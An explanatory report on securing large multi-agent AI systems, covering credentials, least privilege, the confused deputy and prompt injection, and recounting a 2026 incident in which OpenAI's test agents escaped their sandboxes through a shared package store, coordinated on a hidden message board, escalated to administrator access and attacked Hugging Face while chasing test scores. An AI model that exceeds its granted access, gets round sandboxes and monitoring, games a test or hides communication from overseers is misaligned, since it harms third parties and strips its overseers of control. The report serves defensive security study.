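# Securing large multi-agent AI systems: access control, credentials and the retirement of vulnerable agents

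## How a large agent system works and what access control means in it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A tool can be anything the program can call, such as a database query, an email service, a payment system or a web browser. Some organisations now run hundreds of agents at once, and the agents pass work to one another. Some systems also create further agents without a person asking for them, according to joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

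Access control means deciding which people and programs may read or change which resources. It is much older than agent systems and developed around computers that many people shared. Most of its vocabulary applies easily to agents, but some of its assumptions fit them poorly.

### One claim, 300 agents

A hypothetical insurer handles its claims with 300 agents. One agent, the orchestrator, divides a task among nine team leads, which divide their parts among 290 workers, roughly 32 to a team. The team leads and workers are called sub-agents because each receives part of a task. The workers read documents, query records, message customers and prepare payments.

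On Monday morning a claims manager types a goal: clear the burst-pipe claims that came in over the weekend. The manager doesn't say how. The orchestrator looks up the claims and hands the household ones to a team lead, which breaks each claim into pieces. For one claim, a worker reads the plumber's invoice, another checks whether the policy covers water damage, and a third writes to the customer because the invoice has no date. Once the customer has replied, a fourth worker prepares the payment. Each worker returns a short text summary to the team lead, which reports to the orchestrator, and the orchestrator tells the manager that the claim is ready.

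The model can reach a database only by producing text that names a tool and gives the details of the call. The program around the model turns that text into a request to a service and attaches a credential, a secret or signed token that a principal presents to gain access. A principal is any person, agent or service whose requests a system checks for permission. The service sends back a record, the program adds it to the model's input, and the model chooses the next action.

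Each of the insurer's agents holds four credentials, one each for the document store, the customer records, the messaging service and the payments service, for a total of 1,200. Each agent makes 2,000 tool calls a day, so the insurer's services receive 600,000 calls a day, an average of about seven a second. Nobody can read requests that fast, so the limits have to work automatically.

### The guard at the door

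When a worker's query reaches the records service, the service must establish which principal is making the request, which is authentication, and whether that principal may make it, which is authorization. People often confuse the two, and an agent system can authenticate perfectly while neglecting authorization. For example, the insurer may know for certain that worker 217 sent a query but have no rule about which records worker 217 may see.

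A credential's scope is the set of operations it permits on a set of resources. "Read household policies" is a narrow scope, and "read and change all customer records" is a wide one. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) separates several other ideas that the word "access" tends to blur. The claims manager has authority over a range of claims. By setting the goal, the manager makes a grant, which delegates part of that authority to an agent under stated conditions. If the insurer wants a human to confirm any payment above $5,000, that confirmation is an approval. An agent can also have a tool available without having permission to use it. Permission at one step does not carry over to the next, so permission to read a customer's medical report does not by itself allow a worker to send it to an outside translation service.

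A policy enforcement point, a component outside the model, enforces these rules by allowing or refusing each request. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes an impenetrable wall around each protected object, with a guard at a door, and the enforcement point is that guard. The insurer would put one in front of the records service. It checks that the credential is genuine and unexpired, then that the scope covers this operation on this record, and either forwards the query or returns an error. These checks don't require a language model, and persuasive writing has no effect on an enforcement point built without one.

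The protection a guard provides depends on the credential it checks. Many credentials in agent systems are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. Saltzer and Schroeder noted the same weakness in a vault's combination, since anyone with a copy can obtain any of the diamonds inside. If an agent leaks a bearer token into a log file or a message, anyone who reads it has the agent's access.

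Their paper sets out eight design principles, and two of them matter most for agents. Least privilege means that every program and user operates with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident and shortens the investigation. If the insurer's invoice readers cannot prepare payments, nobody has to examine them when a payment goes astray.

The other principle is complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder meant this to cover start-up, recovery and shutdown as well as normal running, and they distrusted designs that reuse the result of an earlier check to save time. The joint guidance gives a hypothetical example of how this shortcut could go wrong with agents. A customer-support system grants broad access to a third-party scheduling component at start-up, and an attacker later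 takes over the component. Because the agent still relies on the earlier permission, the attacker gets into account management and from there into billing and refunds. Stale permissions are already a common fault in ordinary software.

Speed is a poor excuse for skipping the checks. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, measured about 2.6 microseconds for each authorization decision in a small test program on a laptop. At that rate the insurer's 600,000 daily calls would need under two seconds of computing. A real enforcement point would add network delay, though still little beside the time a model takes to respond. (Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product of this kind.)

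### The confused deputy

A system can check every request against the rules and still let someone do harm, because the program making the request may have authority that the person behind it lacks. Hardy (1988) named this problem in *The Confused Deputy*, using what he called a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare had a compiler, a program that translates a programmer's code into a form the machine can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, SYSX, so the staff gave it permission to write files there. SYSX also contained the company's billing file. Users could name a file to receive optional debugging output, and one user who had learned the billing file's name supplied that. The operating system checked that the compiler could write in SYSX and allowed the write, and the billing information was lost.

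No check failed here. The user had no right to overwrite the billing file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", its own and the user's, and had no way to indicate which one it was relying on for a given write. He considered having the compiler screen file names but found no sensible rule, because some requests to write into SYSX were legitimate and the billing file wasn't the only sensitive one. The code was correct when it was written and became wrong only when somebody gave the compiler an extra permission.

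Hardy's solution was to have the user supply a capability instead of a file name. A capability is an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. A user without rights to the billing file has no such token and so cannot attempt the trick.

The insurer has the same problem with higher stakes. Customers can't prepare payments, but a worker with a payments credential can, and that worker reads what customers send. Anyone who gets the worker to prepare the wrong payment is using the insurer's authority, and the policy enforcement point receives a valid request from a known agent. The Tymshare user had to go through a defined slot in a fixed command, but an agent that reads letters has no such restriction on its input.

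### Prompt injection, and why agents differ from ordinary software

Prompt injection is text in an agent's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. An attacker who can get text into that input needs no password or account. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model may follow it. In the insurer's system, the instruction could be a sentence in an invoice.

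David C argues that there is a good chance prompt injection will never be properly fixed in the way SQL injection was, although security engineers often compare the two. In SQL injection, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. David C argues that models offer no place to make this separation, because the developer's instructions, the user's goal and the contents of the invoice reach the model as one run of text, and the model predicts what comes next. The article calls such a system an "inherently confusable deputy".

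In a conventional claims program, a programmer has fixed in code which step can follow which, so an odd invoice can produce a wrong total but can't add a new step. An agent, as Zhou and Zhang put it, works out its control flow at run time from language that mixes instructions with outside observations. This also makes agents useful, because if the invoice refers to a second quote in an attachment, the worker should open it. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that an agent has to take some direction from what it reads, since even a tool's documentation changes its behaviour. In their view, whether a change of plan is helpful or hostile depends on where the text came from and how far it alters the task. Current systems have trouble establishing where an instruction came from.

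This makes the 1975 principles harder to apply. Least privilege assumes that somebody knows what the job requires. The developer of a phone app can list its permissions in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast this with an agent whose user asks it to comment on issue 745 in a software project. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box, but have no access to anything else in the project. Nobody could have written that rule before the request arrived. Complete mediation is also harder, because one action by an agent can affect several other services, and when an agent works by clicking on a screen, the guard has very little information with which to judge each action.

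Models have become much better at resisting prompt injection. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces benchmark results from July 2026. Against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. The Decoder reported that no attack worked on Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios with browser agents. An organisation choosing a model should look at these results, including those for weaker variants, especially if it hopes to save money by running its worker agents on one. Against GPT-5.6 Luna, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 43.9% of the time.

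But the insurer can't limit the number of attempts, because anybody may file a claim. If the 0.2% rate carried over to its mail, a thousand hostile letters would produce about two hijacked workers, though the rate may not carry over, since benchmark attacks differ from invoices. Christodorescu and colleagues point out more generally that when a guard refuses 99% of improper requests, an attacker can still look for the other 1%.

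OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reaches a similar view, based on the company's own products. It likens the most effective attacks to social engineering, the manipulation of people by plausible stories, and reports that filters meant to separate hostile text from innocent text usually miss well-developed attacks. It compares an agent to a customer-service employee who may give refunds. The employer trains the employee but expects some customers to lie successfully, so a separate system caps the refunds.

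### The usual arrangement, and a stricter standard

Many agent systems have no such cap. Dantuluri and Sundi describe what they consider common practice, in which the first agent receives one broad bearer credential and passes it unchanged to every sub-agent and tool, and only the model's own reasoning limits what they do with it. They built a small system like this and gave an attacker control of an agent's model. The agent could misuse its authority and take on permissions outside its task, a stolen credential could be used from elsewhere, and a compromised sub-agent had far more access than its task required. The vendor's researchers have an interest in finding fault with the default, but the result follows almost directly from the design, and their tests of real agent frameworks provide evidence about how authority passes between agents.

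At the insurer, this arrangement would replace the four credentials with one that opens documents, records, messages and payments, and all 300 agents would hold a copy. Keeping four wouldn't help much if every agent held all four at full scope. The limits would be instructions in the prompt, such as never to prepare a payment above $5,000 without approval. A worker might follow that instruction for months and then ignore it once an attacker's text has taken hold, because the instruction is only another sentence in its input.

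In another of the joint guidance's scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent wide access to finance systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction" and reviews the permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker who compromises a minor tool can then alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

Dantuluri and Sundi propose a stricter test: even if an attacker controls everything the model produces, the agent should be unable to exceed the authority explicitly given to it. An agent system should meet this standard regardless of how good its model is, and even when there is no attacker. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents escaped its control and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Meeting the standard depends on the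 enforcement points and the identity system working correctly, which Dantuluri and Sundi assume.

A system can meet this standard and still let a hijacked agent misuse the authority it has, as the compiler did. If the insurer explicitly gives all 300 agents access to every payment, a hijacked worker can pay out on any claim without exceeding its authority. The standard therefore means little unless the grants are narrow. If a worker's grant covers only one claim and one payee, up to the amount on the invoice, an attacker who takes over that worker can get a bad claim paid but can't reach other customers' claims. Whether even that is tolerable depends on the work. The five governments' agencies advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which on a plain reading would keep the insurer's agents away from payments altogether.

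## What happened when many agents shared one credential: OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running to train and test its own models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No outside attacker was behind them, and nobody had told them to access Hugging Face. Their route there began in May with a credential that many agents shared, which they at first used without breaking into anything.

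The fullest account is the technical report OpenAI published in August. OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers in the cloud, and in most training and testing it meant to keep the agents apart from one another. Many had no internet access. The sandboxes could get software packages, which are bundles of ready-made code, from an internal store that downloaded them from the internet and kept copies. The store was JFrog's product Artifactory. Many agents shared this service, and by design many research workloads (jobs such as training runs) presented the same credential to it.

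### Notes in the package store

On 8 May, an agent in a training run had a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive. It couldn't reach them, so the task was impossible, which OpenAI hadn't intended. The agent still tried to make the package store fetch the files. It failed, but happened to write a file of its own into the store. Four days later, an agent that needed a protein database file reasoned that another agent might have a copy and left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" It didn't expect much to come of the note, and the excerpt of its reasoning in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) ends with "but likely no".

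The next day other agents began to find such notes and add their own, and over time the store became a message board. Agents posted there without exploiting a flaw, because the shared credential let them leave files where other agents could read them, which installing a package doesn't require.

OpenAI had neither separate credentials for each agent nor a write-protected store, and at this stage the missing write protection mattered more. Separate credentials would have let OpenAI trace a note to its sender and cut off that agent without disturbing the rest. But if those credentials all permitted writing, the agents could still have used the store as a message board. Read-only access would have prevented them from posting any notes there.

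The insurer could make the same mistake even if it does no security research. Suppose its 300 agents share one login that lets them edit a library of letter templates. An agent that can't find a plumber's invoice could save a question there, and an agent working on an unrelated claim could answer with a document from another customer's file. The library would accept both messages as permitted edits.

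### An indirect route to the internet

By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the store by exploiting a server-side request forgery flaw, which let them make the store send requests on their behalf. The store was a confused deputy, like the Tymshare compiler, because the agents used its authority to connect to the internet. They then shared the method on the message board.

OpenAI had closed the direct route from these sandboxes but left an indirect one open, because no control outside the store limited where the store could connect. At about this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of internet access that the rules didn't allow.

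A month later, on 26 June, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. Agents in the test used a flaw in how the store renewed its tokens to turn the shared credential into an administrator's. The credential's blast radius, meaning everything someone can reach or change through it, now included the whole store. Over the following week, the agents set up lasting accounts and ran their own commands on the store.

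On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about network scanning inside the research environment. Responders traced the scanning to the ExploitGym agents and found that they were using the store to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop, and OpenAI does not explain why. Perhaps the activity looked normal because the run was a test of the agents' ability to carry out attacks. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's later admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

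### The response of 5 July

The store broke down late on 4 July under the volume of agent activity. The next day, responders found an unauthorized account on it, along with added scripts that could run commands. They took the store offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials, which means cancelling them before they expired. By the end of 6 July, OpenAI had also removed the shared credential from new research workloads, blocked the parts of the store with the known flaw, limited the kinds of request agents could make, and told JFrog about the flaw. It brought up a fresh copy of the store, which wiped the message board. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

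At six minutes past midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again. By that afternoon they were posting messages.

Revoking a credential doesn't keep an agent out of a service that doesn't require one. The rebuilt store still accepted some changes from programs that presented no credential, and an agent used this to start a new board. Simon Willison, a software developer who compiled a timeline from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, describes the same gap. On 9 July the store issued access tokens valid for a year to anonymous callers, although later attempts to gain administrator privileges failed. OpenAI had tightened one check but left another way in unchecked, which violates Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that a system must check every access.

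The store had also kept its own connection to the internet, so after the known flaws were blocked, the agents needed only one new flaw, which they found.

Part of the problem was that information wasn't shared within the company. The responders of 27 June had identified the message board, but OpenAI writes that the board's existence and the significance of the messages "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for the July response. They repaired a compromised server but did not know to look for the communication between agents that had spread the methods for compromising it. Clearing the messages also could not remove what a model had already learned, and the research model behind most of the later activity had trained during the weeks when the board and the internet route were open.

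### How many agents took part

METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' behaviour over six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its usual safeguards off for the test.

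These counts are approximate. They cover one board, and agents also communicated elsewhere, though OpenAI estimates that this board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that passed through the store. The investigators also had to rely on AI agents for most of the reading, and those agents made errors that sometimes went unnoticed for a while. The figure of 700 could therefore be somewhat off, but hundreds of agents certainly took part.

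The agent that started the board had concluded that its task was impossible, and it posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Wijk and colleagues point out that posting took only the minimal permissions needed to install packages and that, as they understand it, the store's design doesn't hide users' activity from one another. So giving each agent a narrow credential would not have been enough by itself, because even the store's minimum access let agents leave messages.

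On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts could write to Hugging Face's platform, and posted the credentials to the board. Because these were bearer tokens, any agent that read the board could use them to act as those users, even if it had never searched for credentials itself. Responsibility for the missing control lay partly outside OpenAI, with the people who had left live credentials in public. In an update to its first statement on the incident, OpenAI (2026) reported that its agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

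Credentials from inside Hugging Face spread the same way. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July, a malicious dataset made a Hugging Face server disclose some of its production secrets. They were on the message board 26 minutes later. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol took one such credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset.

The lack of identities eventually caused problems for the agents themselves. Anyone could post under any name, and on 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, and by the end of that day at least 19 had published keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message, apparently without checking the signature.

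### Inside Hugging Face

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. According to the disclosure, the malicious dataset ran code on a worker, a machine that processes datasets. The intruder then took control of the underlying machine, harvested cloud and cluster credentials, and over a weekend moved into several internal clusters, which are groups of machines each managed as one system. With those credentials, the intruder could go from a flaw in one data-processing service to systems that had nothing to do with processing datasets.

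According to OpenAI's report, the company's agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on a single worker to having administrator-level access across multiple clusters in under 13 hours.

Hugging Face also had a connector credential that several clusters shared and that carried broad administrative permissions, according to SOC Prime's *Hugging Face Breach*, which draws on Hugging Face's later technical timeline. After stealing it, the agents had administrator access to two clusters almost immediately. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* says more generally that nearly every step after the first foothold used either a credential the systems were built to accept or a permission they had already granted. Both are secondary accounts, and SOC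 Prime sells security products, but OpenAI's chronology is consistent with them and repeatedly describes agents finding a key in one place and using it in another.

Narrow permissions limited what an agent could do in at least one instance. The agent obtained temporary credentials belonging to a single Hugging Face machine, which let it read information about that machine and a program running on it. Its attempts to list resources across the wider cluster and read the cluster's stored secrets were denied. The agent was no less capable or persistent than the others running on the same model, but its credentials gave it little access.

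Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters. It found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets. Its defence was only part of what ended the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, about 01:30 on 12 July, probably because some outside process killed their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

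### A signing key in readable storage

OpenAI still hadn't noticed. On 13 July, its agents had used another flaw in the package store to run their own code on it, and had taken the key the store used to sign administrator tokens. A stolen token works only until it expires or someone revokes it, but anyone with the signing key can make new tokens that the store will accept as genuine.

On 19 July, agents in a separate test found material from this theft in a part of the store that anyone could read without a credential. The earlier agents had left the encrypted key there, along with the means to decrypt it and code to produce tokens. The new agents used these to make themselves administrators again. They ran on a different internal model with different training, so withdrawing the model behind the first theft would not have prevented the second break-in.

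From the store, the agents took over a cloud cluster and reached the service where OpenAI kept secrets for its research systems. They read 956 secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. That tool had raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, more than two and a half hours before the agents read the secrets, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, then shut down the test and withdrew the models.

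The control that failed at this stage was the removal of leftover secrets. OpenAI didn't know the signing key had been stolen, so it couldn't have replaced the key in response, but it could have routinely searched the store's readable areas for keys and tokens, or replaced the signing key on a schedule. The insurer's equivalent would be a payments credential in an old log file. If one worker leaks the credential into the log in March and another reads the log in June, fixing or retiring the first worker doesn't stop the second from getting the credential.

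### What better access control could have prevented

Some security engineers think this is the whole explanation. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, calls it a classic failure of segregation, in which supposedly isolated agents could all reach one shared component that had network access. Designers of modern sandboxes, such as those in web browsers, assume that something will eventually break out and plan to limit the damage, but Horatau thinks OpenAI did not. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, likewise traces the escalation to one piece of shared infrastructure with broader access than it needed.

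OpenAI accepts that security failed but finds that alignment failed too, because the models did not behave as their developers intended. It names four patterns: cheating to earn a higher score, persisting at tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorization, and adopting other agents' goals. As evidence of persistence, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among the 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems outside their task.

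*Deviant Machines* (2026) compares accounts of the agents' motive, which differ slightly. Hugging Face inferred that the agents wanted the test's answers. The METR and Redwood investigators found that they mostly wanted to learn how the test was scored, hoping to trick it. OpenAI reports that most of the agents already had the correct answer but wrongly believed that the scoring would also check how they had obtained it. The attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

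The agents also had instructions in ExploitGym's prompt to use one specified flaw in one target program, with a warning that other approaches would fail. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some refused, and one called the intrusion "clearly unethical", but more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined in. Even though no attacker was writing to the agents, the instructions in their prompt were no more dependable than they would be at the insurer.

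Better access control could have left the agents with far fewer ways to pursue their goals, though it wouldn't have changed the goals themselves. If the store had been read-only and had checked every request, a stuck agent would have had no easy place to ask for help. Without an outward route through the store, the agent would also have been unable to use 14 credentials exposed on the public internet.

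*Replication of Agentic Security Events*, a November 2026 study, provides some experimental support for the first of these claims. It recreated the start of the incident and compared agents whose configuration listed a shared message board with agents whose configuration listed a read-only mirror instead. One line listing the board was enough for agents to start coordinating on it, but the experiment reproduced only that first step. None of the 233 agents holding keys opened the board, so no keys passed between agents.

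The argument from access control is limited because an agent that becomes the package store's administrator can undo any restriction the store itself enforces, and the agents found several previously unknown flaws in the store. A read-only setting inside the store might have stopped the notes in May and still have failed in late June. The limit on outward connections therefore needed to sit in a separate component that the agents couldn't reach through the store. OpenAI's rebuilt isolation follows this reasoning.

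Better-behaved models would also help. In preliminary experiments by OpenAI, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when the test used the instructions and surrounding software that its customers use. Applied roughly to this incident, that reduction would leave about seven attackers instead of 700. Even seven might be too many, because a single agent found the 14 credentials and posted them for the others.

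## Estimating how exposure grows with the number of agents

The number of agents is a poor measure of exposure by itself. Four quantities need separate counts: the entry points where an attacker can get text or code into the system, the credentials an attacker can steal from it, the communication paths through which one agent can influence another, and the blast radius, which is what an attacker can reach through one compromised agent or credential. As a system grows, the number of credentials usually grows in proportion to the number of agents, and the number of communication paths can grow with its square, but the blast radius doesn't have to grow.

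The insurer's credentials are easy to count because each new agent brings four, but entry points are harder to count. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) derives five kinds from a formal model of an agent system. Hostile text can arrive in a user's request, a tool's result, a document that the agent retrieves from a database, or a message from another agent, and an organisation can also install a hostile third-party agent. The last two exist only where there are several agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies add that every tool, data source and memory store widens the attack surface, so a system can gain entry points without gaining any agents. Adding agents also need not add entry points, since a customer's letter is one entry point whether the insurer has 30 workers or 300 to read it.

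### The chance of at least one compromise

Suppose an attacker has a probability p of compromising any given agent in a month. The agent then stays clean with probability 1 − p. If the agents' fates are independent, all N of them stay clean with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance that the attacker compromises at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p at 0.1%, this gives a chance of 0.3% for 3 agents, 3% for 30, 26% for 300 and 95% for 3,000. The chance rises almost in proportion to the number of agents at first, then flattens as it nears certainty.

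Real values for p are hard to find, because experiments usually measure success per attempt. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports a large set of such measurements from a public competition. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models, and between 0.5% and 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to cause, so the researchers treat these rates as an upper bound for a single exchange. The models are also older than those in the July 2026 benchmark.

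The same formula works for attempts if N counts hostile letters instead of agents. At the competition's lowest rate, 0.5%, 300 hostile letters would give a 78% chance of at least one hijacked worker. At the 0.2% measured for Claude Opus 5, the chance would be 45%. Counting letters is probably better for a system that reads outside mail. If the insurer adds workers to handle more mail, the risk rises, but if it divides the same mail among more workers, the chance of some compromise stays about the same.

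### When one flaw affects every agent

The formula assumes independence, but the insurer's 300 agents are far from independent because they all run on one model, with the same few tools and probably much the same prompt.

At the opposite extreme, any flaw that affects one agent affects all 300. With p still at 0.1%, the chance of at least one compromise in a month falls from 26% to 0.1%, but any compromise now extends to every agent. The attacker compromises an average of 0.3 agents a month in either case. However, the chance of losing all 300 agents to a shared flaw is 1 in 1,000, while the chance of losing five or more independent agents is only about 1 in 65,000. When flaws are shared, the independent formula overstates the chance of an incident and badly understates the chance of a large one.

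Real systems fall between the extremes. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models. In the Claude and GPT families, which were among the hardest to attack, at least half worked again. So if somebody finds wording that hijacks one of the insurer's workers and puts it in 300 claims, the chance that it also hijacks a second worker is closer to 50% than to 0.1%. One family of attacks, with only small changes in wording, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

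The attacker also pays for the search only once. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of attacks that spread through shared files, an automated search for a working attack used $1.71 worth of calls to the weakest model and $199 worth to GPT-5.6 Luna, not counting the calls made by the searching agent. That is cheap for an attack that might work on hundreds of agents.

Shared weaknesses also make agents less reliable at checking each other's work. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for systems whose agents run on one model and can all fail on the same input. When they fail together, their agreement looks like confirmation. If the insurer has a second worker review each payment, an invoice that fools the first worker may also fool the second. In that case the review adds little protection.

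Using several different models should help, though by less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many distinct attacks it takes to break every model in a pool. For eight models from five developers, the average was 5.4, or fewer than one attack per model. It fell to 4.1 after the researchers trained all eight further on the outputs of another model, DeepSeek-R1, and to 3.8 after more training on the outputs of Claude Opus 4.6. Developers often train models on a stronger model's outputs, so two models with different names may have learned from the same model and share some of its weaknesses. The attacks in the study made models answer harmful requests, which isn't the same as hijacking an agent through an invoice, but in both cases exposure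 depends on how many distinct attacks it takes to break every model.

Ordinary mistakes follow a similar pattern. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would if their errors were independent, and a majority vote among five of them improved reliability by less than half the expected amount.

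### Counting the paths between agents

If every agent can reach every other, each of N agents has N − 1 partners. Counting each pair once gives N(N − 1)/2 paths. The insurer's 300 agents would have 44,850 paths, and doubling the number of agents to 600 would roughly quadruple that to 179,700.

The insurer's agents form a tree instead. Every agent except the orchestrator has one path upward, so there are N − 1 paths, or 299, with nine between the orchestrator and the team leads and 290 between the leads and their workers. The tree also lengthens the routes. Hostile text from a household worker must pass through its team lead, the orchestrator and another team lead to reach a motor worker. If each of the four handovers succeeds half the time, the text arrives about 6% of the time.

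One shared service that all the agents can read from and write to undoes this. It adds only 300 lines to a diagram, one from each agent to the service, but any worker can now leave text where any other worker will find it. All 44,850 pairs therefore have a path again, and the household worker's text needs one handover instead of four. OpenAI's package store had this effect on agents that were supposed to be working separately.

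An organisation that counts only the messages it intended its agents to send will miss any other paths between them. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 deployments of public tests for agents to see which let supposedly separate runs exchange information. One deployment put each run in its own container, an isolated environment for a program, but connected the containers to the same network by default. The researchers passed freshly generated text from one container to another using only the tools an agent would have. They had told the receiving program where to look, so the test showed that a path existed but not that agents would discover it. The direct transfer failed in a different deployment, which gave each run its own network. The researchers also point out that a lasting shared file can connect runs that never overlap in time.

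### Whether more agents can be safer

An organisation can use more agents to divide up access. The arithmetic partly supports this as a reason to add them, although the analysis so far makes adding agents look like a mistake.

If each agent has a 1% chance of being compromised, a single agent that can reach 1,000 customer records exposes all of them 1% of the time, or 10 records on average. A group of 100 isolated agents that can each reach a different 10 records also exposes 10 on average, because an average of one agent is compromised. But the chance of at least one incident is 1% with the single agent and 63% with the 100 agents.

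The better choice depends on whether large leaks or frequent ones do more harm. With 100 independent agents, the chance of losing more than 50 records is about 0.05%, compared with 1% with the single agent. An insurer that could survive many small leaks but not one enormous one should choose the 100. But if every compromise triggers a $50,000 investigation regardless of its size, the expected cost is $500 with one agent and $50,000 with 100.

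The comparison is also slightly biased against the narrow agents, because it assigns each one the same 1% risk as the single agent. If the risk comes from hostile mail and each narrow agent reads a hundredth of it, a more reasonable figure is 0.01% each. The chance of some incident is then about 1%, as with the single agent, but expected exposure falls from 10 records to 0.1. This is the strongest case for many narrow agents, and it fits the insurer reasonably well, since each claim's documents need to go only to the workers on that claim.

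These estimates assume that the agents have separate access. If the 100 agents share one credential that opens all 1,000 records, compromising any one agent exposes every record. With p at 1%, expected exposure rises to about 634 records.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one compromise | Records exposed by one compromise | Expected records exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, p = 1% | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |
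| 100 isolated agents, p = 1% each | 63% | 10 | 10 |
| 100 isolated agents, p = 0.01% each | 1% | 10 | 0.1 |
| 100 agents with one shared credential, p = 1% each | 63% | 1,000 | about 634 |

A shared flaw can also remove most of the advantage of isolating agents. If an attack works on either all 100 isolated agents or none, and the attacker sends it to each one, the insurer loses all 1,000 records 1% of the time, just as it would with a single agent. With narrow credentials, the attacker still has to deliver the attack 100 times, which gives somebody a chance to notice.

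### Spread from one agent to another

Isolation also matters because a compromised agent can compromise others. Epidemiologists describe spread with a reproduction number, R, the average number of new cases that each case causes. Here, a case is a compromised agent. In the simplest version of the model that Wu and colleagues use, R is the number of agents that receive something from a compromised agent before it recovers or someone stops it, multiplied by the chance that each recipient adopts the bad behaviour.

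R is the average number of other agents that each compromised agent goes on to compromise. If R is below 1, the spread dies out, and one initial compromise leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) compromised agents, including the first. That is 2 agents when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the spread can continue until too few uncompromised agents remain to sustain it.

If one of the insurer's compromised workers sends a single summary to its team lead, and the lead adopts the hostile instruction 30% of the time, the worker causes an average of 0.3 new compromises. If the worker can also edit a letter template that 20 other agents read, and each is equally susceptible, it causes an average of six more. The increase comes from the number of agents that read the worker's output, as the model is no worse at resisting attacks than before.

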